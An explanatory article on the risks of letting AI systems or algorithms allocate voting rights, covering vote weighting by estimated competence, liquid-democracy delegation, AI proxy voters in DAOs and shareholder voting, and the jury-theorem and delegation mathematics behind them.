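# Risks of letting AI allocate decision rights in organizations and polities

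## How an algorithm can decide who has a say

A decision right is a recognized entitlement to make a decision or to have a counted say in it, such as a shareholder's vote or a department head's authority over a budget. Constitutions, statutes and company charters usually determine who holds these rights. Some organizations now let software decide part of this, and some proposals would let AI systems decide much more. The software in these schemes is an allocator. It sets how much each person's vote counts, passes votes from one person to another, or casts votes in place of people who don't vote. The formula or procedure it follows is its allocation rule.

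The problem of choosing who should exercise a decision right is older than the software. Jensen and Meckling (1992) call it the "rights assignment problem" in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*. Good decisions need relevant knowledge, and much of that knowledge is hard to transfer, such as an operator's feel for the quirks of one machine. An organization can move the knowledge to the people with authority, or move the authority to the people with knowledge. Jensen and Meckling observed that designers of information systems had worked hard on moving knowledge, while moving authority had received little attention. An allocator moves authority. It also faces what they call the control problem, because people who receive a decision right may use it for their own ends.

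### One committee, three kinds of allocation

Suppose a committee of ten must fund one of two flood defences, a sea wall or a pumping station. Six members favour the wall and four favour the pumps. Under an equal-weight majority, where everyone votes directly and each ballot counts once, the wall wins 6–4.

An allocator can set each member's voting weight, which is the number of votes the member's ballot counts for. Suppose it doubles the weight of three members with engineering training, all of whom favour the pumps. The pumps go from four votes to seven and now beat the wall, which has six, even though every member voted both times and nobody changed their mind.

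The allocator can also route votes. Suppose the treasurer and the secretary both lean towards the wall but have not read the papers. The allocator passes the treasurer's vote to the secretary, then passes both votes to a hydrologist who favours the pumps. The hydrologist is now a delegate, a person who receives other people's votes and casts them or passes them on. The hydrologist casts all three votes for the pumps, which win 6–4.

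An algorithm can also cast votes for people who are absent. Suppose three of the wall's supporters are travelling. If nobody votes in their place, the pumps win 4–3. An AI delegate, meaning an AI system that votes on behalf of a person or group, could predict how each of the three would have voted. If all three predictions are correct, the wall wins 6–4, as it would have with everyone present. One mistake produces a tie, and two mistakes give the pumps a 6–4 win, even though the full committee would have chosen the wall.

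In each version, the outcome is still decided by counting the members' votes. If an AI read both proposals and ordered the pumping station itself, there would be no votes to allocate. An AI with its own seat is a separate case, because its vote doesn't represent anyone else's. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave an AI board member called SKAI voting rights in 2025. According to *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026), SKAI voted on every item at its first meeting and remains on the board as a pilot, although the country's financial regulator says the appointment breaches national law. On the flood committee, such a system would be an eleventh member and would decide the outcome whenever the other ten split evenly.

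AI systems that only give advice are harder to classify, because a recommendation formally allocates no decision rights. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) describes how JPMorgan's asset-management unit has replaced outside voting advisers with an AI platform, Proxy IQ, which analyses data from more than 3,000 company meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on an economic distinction between formal and real authority to argue that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep final approval. The human advisers whom Proxy IQ replaced are a precedent. In the speech *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, Daly (2026), an official of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), complained that a few advisory firms had gained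 de facto power over company policy without buying any shares. Daly was arguing for a change of policy, so the speech is a critic's account, but the mechanism it describes needs no formal transfer of votes.

### Liquid democracy

Routing has a long history, nearly all of it without AI. Its best-known form is liquid democracy, in which each person votes directly or passes the vote to a delegate, who may pass it on again. Delegations are therefore transitive, which is how the treasurer's vote reached the hydrologist through the secretary, though the treasurer never named the hydrologist. Most versions let people pick different delegates for different subjects and take a vote back at any time. Delegations can form a loop, as when two people delegate to each other, and then no vote in the loop is counted unless someone breaks it.

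Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician who wrote as Lewis Carroll, came close to the idea of liquid democracy in *The Principles of Parliamentary Representation* (1884). He wanted to stop votes being wasted on candidates who had more than they needed or too few to win, so he proposed treating each vote as the candidate's "absolute property", to use, transfer or leave idle. Behrens (2017), in *The Origins of Liquid Democracy*, notes that, unlike in the modern scheme, Dodgson's voters could only elect people, not decide issues themselves, and that the pamphlet does not mention a vote being transferred more than once.

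In 1969 the economist James C. Miller, who expected every home to have a computer console within a few decades, proposed that citizens use it to vote on each issue or to name a proxy for as long as they liked. They could withdraw the proxy from one hour to the next. Miller thought this would free representatives to follow their conscience, since one who changed position could immediately look for new supporters. Martin Shubik replied a year later that politics might speed up too much for thoughtful people outside the elite to influence anyone. *Direct Voting and Proxy Voting* (Green-Armytage, 2014) recounts that Shubik wanted every referendum held twice, at least six weeks apart. Only around 2002 did a proposal, by Bryan Ford, explicitly let proxies pass the votes they held on to other proxies. In 2009 Behrens and three colleagues presented LiquidFeedback, software that put the scheme into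 practice, and Pirate Parties in Germany and several other countries adopted it.

In all of these proposals from Miller onwards, the voter chooses the first delegate. An AI allocator that picks the delegate, or ranks the candidates a voter sees, weakens or removes that choice. Evidence from liquid democracy is therefore a good guide to what happens after votes are delegated, such as the formation of long delegation chains and the concentration of many votes in one delegate, but a poorer guide to who would receive votes if an AI allocated them.

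### What equal votes can achieve

Whether moving votes improves a decision depends first on whether the decision can be right or wrong. If the flood committee wants to know which defence will prevent more damage for the money, there is a ground truth, meaning a fact independent of the vote that makes one option correct. A member's competence is then their probability of voting for the correct option. If the members disagree about whose homes deserve protection first, there may be no ground truth.

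For decisions with a ground truth, the benchmark is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out for a majority vote between two options, under these assumptions:

- One option is correct, whatever the vote.
- Every voter has the same competence, *p*, and *p* is above one half.
- The voters are right or wrong independently of one another.

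The probability that the majority is correct then rises as an odd-sized group grows, and it approaches certainty. For *n* voters it is

$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

A group of 101 voters with competence 0.6 casts 60.6 correct votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.9. A majority needs 51, roughly two standard deviations below the average, so the group is right about 98% of the time. Our committee of ten, with the same competence and a coin toss to break ties, is right about 73% of the time. A larger group can make up for weaker judgment, but it has to be much larger. With competence 0.51, it takes more than ten thousand voters to match the 101.

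Below one half, the theorem runs backwards. A group of 101 voters with competence 0.4 is right only about 2% of the time.

Independence is the assumption that fails most often. A secret ballot keeps voters from influencing one another, but they may all have read the same misleading report. Suppose the evidence is sound in four decisions out of five, and each voter then has competence 0.7. In the fifth, the evidence misleads and competence drops to 0.2. Average competence is still 0.6, but a group of 101 will be right almost every time the evidence is sound and almost never when it misleads. Its accuracy is therefore about 80%, instead of the 98% it would reach if votes were independent, and adding voters will not raise it further. For reasons like this, the Stanford Encyclopedia entry rejects the conclusion that huge groups are infallible, but treats as defensible the milder claim that larger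 groups do better than smaller ones.

With these numbers, an allocator that let one expert with competence 0.8 decide alone would improve on the committee of ten but do much worse than the 101 independent voters. Giving more say to the better informed raises the quality of the average vote, but it leaves fewer people whose errors can cancel out.

### The case for allocation

The strongest argument for moving votes is that direct voting by everyone rarely works as it does in the theorem. Green-Armytage points out that citizens who studied every issue would have little time for anything else. If they voted without studying, the results would be close to random or would follow the simplest publicity campaign. If only the few people with spare time voted, some groups would have too little say.

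Many people who have a vote don't use it. *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (Hunter, 2026) reports that individual investors in US companies cast about 30% of their votes, while institutions cast about 77%. Participation is also very low in most decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which are run through blockchain software, usually by votes of token holders. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) gives sensible reasons for not voting. A small holder has almost no chance of changing the result and little incentive to study the question, and an investor with tokens in many projects cannot follow them all. *The mission*, a forum post by Event Horizon, a project that pools votes for small holders in a DAO called Arbitrum, reports that voting power alone did not get its users to participate. In several dozen calls, the project found that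 users cared but lacked the time and energy for the forums, calls and repeated ballots.

Unequal knowledge is another reason to let voters delegate. In Green-Armytage's model, a person who votes directly may misread which option serves their own values, and this error tends to grow the less they know about the issue. Delegating replaces it with the delegate's mistakes about the issue and the voter's mistakes about what the delegate values. A voter delegates only when doing so brings the vote closer to their own position. Adding the option to delegate to a direct democracy can therefore only make votes more accurate, provided people know how well informed they and their delegates are.

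That proviso matters a great deal for AI. Strnad likewise assumes that voters can work out exactly how likely they are to be right, calls this assumption very strong, and still finds inherent weaknesses in passing votes to others. An AI allocator does not start with that knowledge and has to estimate, from outside, who knows what and who shares whose values. The case against making everyone vote on everything themselves is sound, but it supports voluntary delegation more directly than it supports letting an algorithm decide who has a say.

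### What is in use and what is proposed

Votes are already routinely weighted by formula. Most DAOs give one vote per token. *Hello NEAR Community! I’m AK, your new Head of Governance* explains that House of Stake, which governs the NEAR blockchain, gives time-weighted voting power to holders who lock up their tokens. Such formulas reward money or commitment. Weighting votes by estimated ability is rarer. The hedge fund Bridgewater has used ratings of its employees to do this, and one proposal relies on a competence test written by people's peers.

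Token holders in many DAOs can also delegate their votes, and some DAOs now encourage them to. ENS, a DAO that manages a naming system for blockchain addresses, set aside 90,000 of its tokens for a three-month pilot from July 2026, according to avsa.eth's *Delegation Incentives Program*. The pilot aims to shift voting power from idle wallets to active delegates, though holders still choose where their votes go.

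Votes can be cast for absent people without AI. Hunter describes programs, cleared by SEC staff for Exxon Mobil, Goldman Sachs and Tesla, in which individual shareholders sign a standing instruction to vote with the board at every meeting. Companies made little use of them in the 2026 season. AI delegates have gone further in DAOs. Event Horizon now runs agents that vote for its users, each with that user's profile and memory. According to Event Horizon's *Technical specifications*, all the agents share the same model weights and document store. They are therefore likely to share errors, which makes it hard to assume the independence that the jury theorem requires. *DAO-AI* (2025) reported that, in a simulation, an AI agent's votes matched the final results of DAO ballots about 93% of the time, but this figure does not measure whether those results were right. House of Stake is also developing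 its own AI delegates, according to its *Stanford OpenLab Research Partnership*.

AI delegates remain a proposal for public elections. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) describes a system that would vote for a person when their past behaviour makes their position clear and ask them when it does not. The article calls the idea speculative. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has suggested similar personal voting agents.

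### Four ways it can go wrong

Concentration is the degree to which a few voters or systems hold the voting weight or voting power. Voting power is a person's ability to change the outcome, and it need not be proportional to weight. If the flood committee's allocator routed six of the ten votes to the hydrologist, the hydrologist would have 60% of the weight and all of the power. Real DAOs come close to this without any AI. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 370 proposals in two of them, Compound and Uniswap, in which as few as three to five voters could decide most votes.

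People can manipulate an allocation rule once they know, or can guess, what it rewards. A committee member might study for the test that sets the weights without learning anything about floods. Online, one person can also pose as many people. Event Horizon guards against this by making each user obtain a digital token before creating an agent, though its documentation describes this safeguard as lightweight.

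An allocator can also work as designed but serve the wrong goal. The standing instructions for shareholders will raise turnout, but each added vote goes to the board's side unless the shareholder intervenes. The investor James McRitchie called the design "blatantly one-sided" and wanted shareholders to be able to base the instructions on their own priorities. Individual investors who do vote tend to side with management, so the default may suit many of them, but nobody can tell from turnout figures whether it does.

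Finally, people may have good reason to reject an allocation even if it produces better decisions. In September 2024, the Arbitrum DAO delegated 7,000,000 tokens to Event Horizon's pool, before the project turned to AI agents. Members later cut that to 100,000, and Event Horizon's community backed the cut by 189 votes to 25, according to the *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*. One delegate who supported the cut praised the pool's original aim but objected that the DAO had never officially endorsed the change to AI agents. A record of accurate votes would not have answered that objection. The stakes are higher in a state. A law that gave more votes to citizens whom an allocator rated as competent would create an epistocracy, a system that gives more knowledgeable people more political power by law. Citizens with fewer votes could ask why they should obey its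 laws.

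## Weighting votes by estimated competence

An allocator that sets voting weights has to estimate each person's competence and then convert that estimate into a number of votes. When one of two options is correct, mathematicians know the best way to do the conversion. Estimating competence is much harder, and it causes most of the problems with weighted voting.

### The best weights when competence is known

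Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, looked for the best way to combine the votes of people who share a goal but differ in how well they can judge which option serves it. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, present the same result, which Shapley had proved in 1979. The result assumes that people vote independently, that both options are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes, and that the allocator knows each voter's competence, *p*.

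Someone with competence 0.9 is nine times as likely to be right as wrong. If that person votes for the sea wall, the odds that the wall is the correct choice go up by a factor of nine. If the person votes for the pumps, the odds go down by the same factor. In general the factor is *p*/(1−*p*), and because the votes are independent, the allocator can multiply the factors together:

$$\frac{P(\text{wall correct}\mid\text{votes})}{P(\text{pumps correct}\mid\text{votes})}=\frac{\prod_{i\text{ for wall}}\;p_i/(1-p_i)}{\prod_{i\text{ for pumps}}\;p_i/(1-p_i)}.$$

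The group should choose the wall when this ratio is above one. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the comparison becomes an ordinary weighted vote in which each person's weight is the logarithm of their odds of being right:

$$w_i=\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

No other rule is right more often, because for every pattern of votes this one picks the option more likely to be correct. If the group has reason to favour one option in advance, the weights stay the same and the other option needs a larger majority.

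With natural logarithms, a competence of 0.5 gives a weight of zero, 0.6 gives 0.41, 0.9 gives 2.20 and 0.99 gives 4.60. The weight grows without limit as competence approaches 1. If competence is below 0.5, the weight is negative, so the person's vote counts against the option they chose.

If one member of a five-person committee has competence 0.9 and the other four have 0.6, the first member's weight is 2.20 and the other four weights add up to only 1.62. The first member therefore decides alone, and the committee is right 90% of the time, compared with 78.6% under an equal-weight majority.

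The rule often spreads influence more widely than this. Shapley and Grofman give the example of a group with two members of competence 0.9 and three of 0.6. One strong member deciding alone would be right 90% of the time, and an equal-weight majority would be right 87.7% of the time. With the best weights, the group would be right 92.7% of the time. In effect, the two strong members decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they disagree.

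A member's weight depends only on their own competence, but their voting power also depends on everyone else's. If three members have competence 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the third decides alone under the best rule. If the first member's competence rises to 0.65, the best rule becomes a simple majority, and the third member no longer decides alone even though their weight hasn't changed.

Weighting may change very little in large groups. *One person, one weight* (Baharad, Nitzan and Segal-Halevi, 2022) simulated large groups with randomly drawn skills and found that the best weights were almost always equal or nearly so, and almost always produced the same decision as a simple majority. However, *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) found that letting the most skilled member decide is far more likely to be the best rule than a simple majority is, especially in large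 panels. Both results can hold because a majority vote may match the best rule in nearly every case without matching it for every possible pattern of votes. Both also depend on assumptions about how skill varies. Weighting helps most in small groups whose members differ widely in skill.

Like the jury theorem, the rule requires independent votes. Suppose three members with competence 0.8 all rely on the same forecasting model and always vote alike, while a fourth member has competence 0.9. The three have a combined weight of 4.16 against 2.20, so they win every time and the committee is right 80% of the time. It would be right 90% of the time if it followed the fourth member. Shapley and Grofman suggest treating such a bloc as a single voter. The same correction would apply to AI delegates built on one model, so ten delegates that always make the same mistakes should together get the weight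 of one.

When votes are dependent, agreement can even be evidence that the voters are wrong. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, one of three voters is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which, and each of the other two is usually right. If all three agree, they must all be wrong, because one of them is certain to be.

### When the estimate is wrong

Suppose the allocator rates the first member of the committee of five at 0.9, but that member's true competence is 0.6, the same as everyone else's. The member still decides alone, and the committee is right 60% of the time. Equal weights would have given 68.3%.

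If the member's true competence is *q*, giving them sole control produces the right decision with probability *q*, and an equal-weight majority does so with probability 0.475 + 0.346*q*. These probabilities are equal when *q* is about 0.73, so the allocator can overrate this member by up to 0.17 before equal weights become the better choice.

Limiting the weights makes the mistake less harmful. If the first member gets three votes and the other four get one each, the first member wins unless all four disagree.

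| True competence of first member | Decides alone | Has three votes | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90.0% | 89.0% | 78.6% |
| 0.73 | 73.0% | 74.6% | 72.7% |
| 0.60 | 60.0% | 63.6% | 68.3% |

Compared with sole control, the limit lowers the chance of a correct decision by one percentage point if the high estimate is right and raises it by 3.6 points if the member is no better than the rest.

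Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Distributed Weighting of Experts*, study what happens when the person or program setting the weights is itself unreliable. Their "judge" never learns the correct answer and rates each expert by how often the two of them would agree. A judge with competence *p<sub>j</sub>* therefore estimates the competence of an expert with true competence *p<sub>e</sub>* as

$$p_{je}=p_j\,p_e+(1-p_j)(1-p_e).$$

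In their example, five experts have competences of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The correct weights let the last expert decide alone, which gives 90% accuracy, while equal weights give 82%. A judge who is right only 60% of the time rates the best expert at 0.58 and the others at 0.52 or 0.54. Although these estimates are far off, a vote weighted by them is right 89.8% of the time. The judge's ratings are all too close to one half but keep the experts in the right order, so the best expert is outvoted only when all four others disagree, much as under the limit of three votes.

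A judge whose competence falls below one half ranks the experts in reverse and gives good ones negative weights. In Abramowitz and Mattei's simulations, accuracy changes abruptly at this threshold, and the change is larger when the experts differ more. An AI allocator could therefore be useful even if it is quite imprecise, provided it judges answers correctly more often than not on the questions at hand.

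Using several judges might help. Abramowitz and Mattei prove that averaging the judges' weights is optimal if, for each expert, the geometric mean of the judges' estimated odds equals the expert's true odds. This can hold even when no single judge is accurate. Judges who all pull their ratings towards one half, as in the formula above, cannot meet this condition, because their errors for each expert all go in the same direction.

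Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights*, give a more general reason for optimism. Small errors often don't affect the outcome, because it changes only when the new weights let a different group of voters win. They also prove two results for unbiased estimates, meaning that people whom the allocator rates at 0.7, for example, have an average true competence of 0.7. First, the allocator's forecast of the group's accuracy is correct on average. Second, the accuracy lost through not knowing people's exact competence has an upper limit. For four voters rated at 0.8, 0.75, 0.7 and 0.6, each within 0.05 of the truth, that limit is about five percentage points.

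Bai and colleagues suggest, from numerical examples, that overrating people does more harm than underrating them, but this does not always hold. In the committee of five, rating a member's competence at 0.9 when it is 0.6 loses 8.3 points, while the opposite mistake loses 11.4.

Their proofs also assume that each person's true competence varies independently of everyone else's. A single AI allocator may violate this assumption. If it mistakes fluent writing for knowledge, it will overrate every fluent writer, and adding more voters will not cancel the error.

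### Learning weights from a record

The obvious way to estimate a person's competence is to calculate how often they have been right. When records are short, this method's worst errors are in the highest estimates. Someone who has been right three times out of three has an estimated competence of one, and therefore an infinite weight.

Even a longer record needs correcting for luck. Suppose competence in a population follows a beta distribution, a standard model for unknown probabilities, with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A person who gets nine out of ten decisions right has an expected competence of only 0.69, because people near the average are common and sometimes get lucky. That is below the break-even point of 0.73, so giving this person sole control of the committee of five would be worse than equal weights. If the person had been right 90 times out of 100, their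 expected competence would be 0.84, just high enough for sole control to be the best rule.

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, show that an allocator has a simple optimal rule if it starts with an estimate of how competence is distributed in the population. Without one, no rule is best for every possible set of competences. For very short records, they analyse a cautious alternative that weights each person by their past success rate minus one half. This can work even with a single past decision per person, though it cannot exploit one outstanding expert as the log-odds rule can.

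The log-odds rule needs much more data. Under a condition that Berend and Kontorovich give, guaranteeing with 95% confidence that all five of the committee's weights are within 0.4 of their correct values takes about 7,700 past decisions for the member with competence 0.9. This condition is cautious, and the usual normal approximation suggests that about 460 would be enough. Even then, a committee that made 20 comparable decisions a year would need 23 years, and its members' abilities would have changed by the end. An AI allocator can read far more about each person than a human can, but that doesn't give it more past decisions with known correct answers.

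Another approach skips the estimate and adjusts the weights as results come in. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, designed such a method for combining computer programs that make predictions, but it works in the same way for people:

1. Everyone starts with a weight of one.
2. In each round, the group chooses the option with more total weight behind it.
3. Once the correct answer is known, the algorithm reduces the weight of everyone who was wrong by a fixed proportion.

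Littlestone and Warmuth prove that the group makes at most a constant multiple of log *n* + *m* mistakes, where *n* is the number of members and *m* is the number of mistakes made by the best member. Arora (2014), in *Decision-making under total uncertainty*, gives an explicit version. If each mistake costs a member a fraction η of their weight, with η no more than one half, the group's total number of mistakes, *M*, satisfies

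$$M\le 2(1+\eta)\,m+\frac{2\ln n}{\eta}.$$

The proof tracks the total weight, which starts at *n*. Whenever the group is wrong, at least half the weight was behind the wrong option, so the total shrinks by at least a fraction η/2. But the total can never fall below the weight of the best member, who has lost weight only *m* times. The group therefore cannot keep making mistakes indefinitely unless the best member does too.

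Suppose the best member of a group of ten is wrong in 100 of 1,000 decisions. With η at 0.15, the group will be wrong at most 260 times. Choosing an option at random, with probability proportional to the weight behind it, removes the factor of two from the bound on the average number of errors and brings that bound much closer to the best member's 100 errors.

This guarantee holds without independent voters or known competence, even if someone picks the questions to cause as many mistakes as possible. But the guarantee is weaker than that of the log-odds rule, which can make a group of independent voters more accurate than its best member. The algorithm also concentrates weight quickly. A member who makes 30 more mistakes than the best one ends up with less than 1% of the best member's weight. Littlestone and Warmuth describe a variant that keeps weights from falling below a minimum, so a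 member who was poor at first but later becomes the best can regain influence.

The algorithm's third step is the hardest to meet because it requires the correct answer to become known after each decision. Predictions of share prices and weather meet this requirement easily. The flood committee would wait years for a serious storm, and even then it would see only how the defence it built performed, not how the other would have.

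When no such answers become available, designers use substitutes. Abramowitz and Mattei describe earlier proposals to score people by how often they agree with the majority, which can reward conformity. Other proposals they describe have experts rate one another and combine the ratings the way Google's PageRank combines links between web pages.

### A test in place of a record

A group could also test its members before each vote. Manfredi (2026), in *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information*, proposes a procedure for this called the Epistemic Shared-Choice Mechanism (ESCM). It has six steps:

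1. Each participant writes a few multiple-choice questions about the issue.
2. Other participants review each question for relevance, clarity, bias, factual and scientific accuracy, adherence to agreed principles, and difficulty. Questions with low average quality drop out.
3. Each participant receives a random set of *l* remaining questions, none of which they wrote or reviewed. The sets are of similar difficulty.
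4. Participants answer their questions and then vote on the issue. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong one costs 1/(*q*−1) points, where *q* is the number of possible answers, so that random guessing earns nothing on average.
5. The software converts each score into a bounded voting weight.
6. It adds up the weighted votes and announces the winner.

If participant *i* gives *c<sub>i</sub>* correct answers and *l* − *c<sub>i</sub>* wrong ones, the score is

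$$s_i=\max\left\{s_{\min},\;c_i-\frac{l-c_i}{q-1}\right\},$$

where *s*<sub>min</sub> is a small positive minimum. Dividing by *l* gives a normalized score, $\bar s_i$, which is never above one. Manfredi considers three ways to turn it into a weight:

$$w_i=\bar s_i,\qquad w_i=\bar s_i^{\,k},\qquad w_i=\log\frac{\bar s_i+\varepsilon}{1-\bar s_i+\varepsilon}.$$

The first is linear. In the second, a larger *k* favours high scorers more strongly. The third imitates the log-odds rule, with a small number ε to keep the weights finite. In the tally, a vote for the first option counts as *v<sub>i</sub>* = 1 and a vote for the second as 0. The first option wins if

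$$\sum_i w_i v_i\ge\frac12\sum_i w_i.$$

The choice of formula matters a great deal. The table shows the weights for scores above the minimum on a ten-question test with four possible answers per question, using *k* = 2 and ε = 0.01.

| Correct answers | Linear weight | Squared weight | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.62 |
| 9 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 1.81 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
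| 7 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.22 | −0.13 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.004 | −2.51 |

In the log-odds version, a single wrong answer cuts a top scorer's weight by 60%. When each question has four possible answers, anyone who gets less than 62.5% of the questions right has a negative weight. If a member of the flood committee answers six out of ten questions correctly and votes for the wall, the tally moves slightly towards the pumps. A vote for the wall from a member with three correct answers moves the tally further towards the pumps than the same vote from a member with nine correct answers moves it towards the wall. Manfredi acknowledges that this is no longer weighted voting in the usual sense and recommends the linear or power version to designers who want every vote to count in the direction it was cast.

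The original log-odds rule also gives negative weights, but only to people who are wrong more often than right. ESCM bases its weights on a test score that penalizes guessing, so someone who knows half the answers and guesses the rest has an expected score of 0.5 and a weight of about zero. If that person also knew the right option in half of all two-way decisions and tossed a coin in the others, they would be right 75% of the time, and the log-odds rule would give them a weight of 1.10. Manfredi proves that ESCM's weights approach those of the log-odds rule as the test gets longer and ε gets smaller, but the proof assumes that test scores converge to competence, which the penalty for guessing prevents in such cases.

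Negative weights also give people a reason to vote insincerely. Abramowitz and Mattei note that experts who know their weight is negative can reverse their vote. Bai and colleagues recommend ignoring anyone whose estimated competence is below one half.

Manfredi's main theorem concerns the average strength of the group's signal. Suppose the weights average one, are bounded, and never fall as competence rises. Then

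$$E[w(p)(2p-1)]=E[2p-1]+\mathrm{Cov}\big(w(p),\,2p-1\big).$$

If competence varies and the weights rise with it, the covariance is positive, so weighted votes lean more strongly towards the correct option on average than equal ones do. The group can still be less accurate, because unequal weights also make the total less predictable. Suppose that in a group of 501, on average 1% of people have competence 0.8, the rest have 0.6, and only the 1% get any weight. The average lean towards the correct option roughly triples, but about five people now decide for everyone, and by Manfredi's own approximation the group's accuracy falls from more than 99.9% to about 91%.

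The evidence that ESCM improves accuracy comes from calculations without human participants. Manfredi calculates the approximate accuracy of hypothetical groups of 501 people who take a ten-question test, under several assumptions about how competence varies. The gains are largest when average competence is close to one half, where an equal-weight majority does badly, and shrink as average competence moves away from one half. The log-odds version improves accuracy more than the linear one. Manfredi assumes that votes are independent and sincere, and does not simulate people writing, reviewing and answering questions.

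Several practical problems remain. Participants judge which answers are correct, so a mistake that most of them share could end up in the answer key. The procedure also takes work. If everyone writes two questions and five people review each one, each participant must then review ten questions and answer ten before voting. Manfredi leaves cheating and other manipulation for later research.

### Performance weights in forecasting and expert judgment

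Researchers have tested performance weights on real people, mainly in forecasting and risk analysis. The best-known method is Roger Cooke's classical model, which analysts use when data on a risk are scarce. Experts give ranges for the quantities the analysts want to know and for "seed" quantities whose true values the analysts already have. Experts earn weight if the true values fall inside their ranges about as often as they should and the ranges are narrow enough to be useful. Those who do badly on the seed questions get no weight.

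A method can look good simply because analysts judge it on the same questions they used to set the weights. Later studies therefore set the weights on some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. This corrects for luck, as was also necessary for the person with nine right answers out of ten. Performance weights still usually beat equal weights, but by less than on the original questions.

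David Budescu and Eva Chen weight forecasters by their contribution to the group instead of their individual accuracy. They remove one forecaster at a time and give weight only to those whose removal worsens the group's score. The method beat an equal-weight average on forecasts of current events and economic indicators. It also addresses part of the independence problem, since an accurate forecaster who only repeats what others have said contributes little.

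These results support performance weights where the questions resemble the ones used to set the weights and the answers soon become known. They apply fairly directly to AI systems that make forecasts, because an organization can test them on thousands of past questions, provided the answers were not in their training data. They apply less well to a vote on a flood defence or a merger. The experts in these studies were also giving estimates for someone else to use, so they had no votes to lose and less reason to dispute their scores or try to game them.

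### Competence when people disagree about values

Every result so far assumes that one option is correct. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) describe this as a true ordering of the options by some standard, such as justice, efficiency or the public interest. The log-odds rule also assumes that everyone wants the group to follow the same standard. Strnad states both assumptions and points out that when they fail, a vote at least partly combines preferences. Voters then promote what they want, and knowing more does not make one person's wants more correct than another's.

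Shapley and Grofman offer a way to keep the idea of competence even then. The "correct" option could be defined as the one that a majority of an infinitely large population would choose, and a person's competence as their probability of voting for it. This makes sense if a small committee is trying to represent a large public, but weights based on it can penalize people for belonging to a minority. Someone whose preferences match the majority's in only three decisions out of ten would have competence 0.3 and a log-odds weight of −0.85, so the allocator would count that person's votes against what they wanted.

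A group can also agree on a measurable goal. Strnad suggests that for some DAOs the right decision is arguably the one that maximizes the token's market price, since the price can reflect many things holders value. Competence then means skill at predicting the price. But a holder who mainly uses the network may care more about low fees than about the price, and a weight based on price predictions doesn't reflect how much that preference should count.

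Most real decisions mix facts and values. A hydrology test can identify which members of the flood committee are likely to judge correctly how much damage each defence would prevent, but it can't settle whose homes the town should protect first, which is a question of values. If the engineers who do best on the test also tend to live by the river, giving them more votes also gives riverside residents more influence, and nobody can tell from the final tally how much of the result came from the engineers' knowledge and how much from their interests.

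The committee could use performance weights to estimate the damage under each plan, publish the estimates, and then choose between the plans with equal votes. Someone would still have to decide which kinds of damage to estimate and how to compare a flooded house with a flooded school, and a competence score doesn't give anyone a better claim to make those choices.

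## Passing votes to delegates: what the theorems show

Delegation is another way to give more votes to people who know more, and it doesn't require anyone to score the whole group. Each voter only needs to know someone who understands the issue better. Moving every vote to a better-informed person improves the average vote, but in 2018 Anson Kahng, Simon Mackenzie and Ariel Procaccia proved that the group's decision can still fail to improve, and that voters cannot reliably avoid this if they only know about their own acquaintances. Much of the later theory is about how much that result matters.

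### The model

Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy*, summarize the model that Kahng and colleagues used. One of two options is correct, and each of *n* voters has a competence level and votes independently of the others. A social network connects each voter to the people they could delegate to, and a delegation mechanism determines who votes directly and who delegates to whom. Votes move only to people with strictly higher competence, so loops cannot form. Those who keep their vote cast it along with any they have received, and the option with more votes wins.

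A mechanism is local if each voter's choice depends only on their neighbourhood in the network. People use a local mechanism when they delegate to a colleague they trust without knowing what the rest of the organization is doing. Personal AI assistants also use one when each chooses a delegate from its user's contacts.

Kahng and colleagues measure a mechanism *M* on a network *G* by its gain, the difference between its probability of a correct decision and that of direct voting (an equal-weight majority):

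$$\text{gain}(M,G)=P_M(G)-P_{\text{direct}}(G).$$

They want a mechanism to have two properties:

- **Do no harm:** for any ε above zero, however small, the gain is at least −ε on every sufficiently large network.
- **Positive gain:** there are networks on which delegation does better than direct voting.

Direct voting trivially does no harm, but its gain is always zero. Kahng and colleagues' main theorem is that no local mechanism both does no harm and achieves positive gain.

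### Why local mechanisms fail

Suppose 101 residents of a town each have a 60% chance of voting correctly and can delegate only to an engineer, who has a 70% chance. If everyone votes directly, the town is right about 98% of the time. If all the residents delegate, the engineer decides alone and the town is right 70% of the time, even though each resident delegated to someone more competent.

Delegation raises the expected number of correct votes from 61 to 71 out of 102. But it also raises the standard deviation from about 5 votes to about 47, because all the votes are right or wrong together. A bigger town doesn't help. *When is Liquid Democracy Possible?* (Chatterjee, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) uses a star whose outer voters have competence 2/3 and whose centre has 4/5. As the star grows, the chance of a correct decision approaches 100% under direct voting but stays at 80% under delegation,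 so the loss approaches one fifth and the mechanism violates "do no harm".

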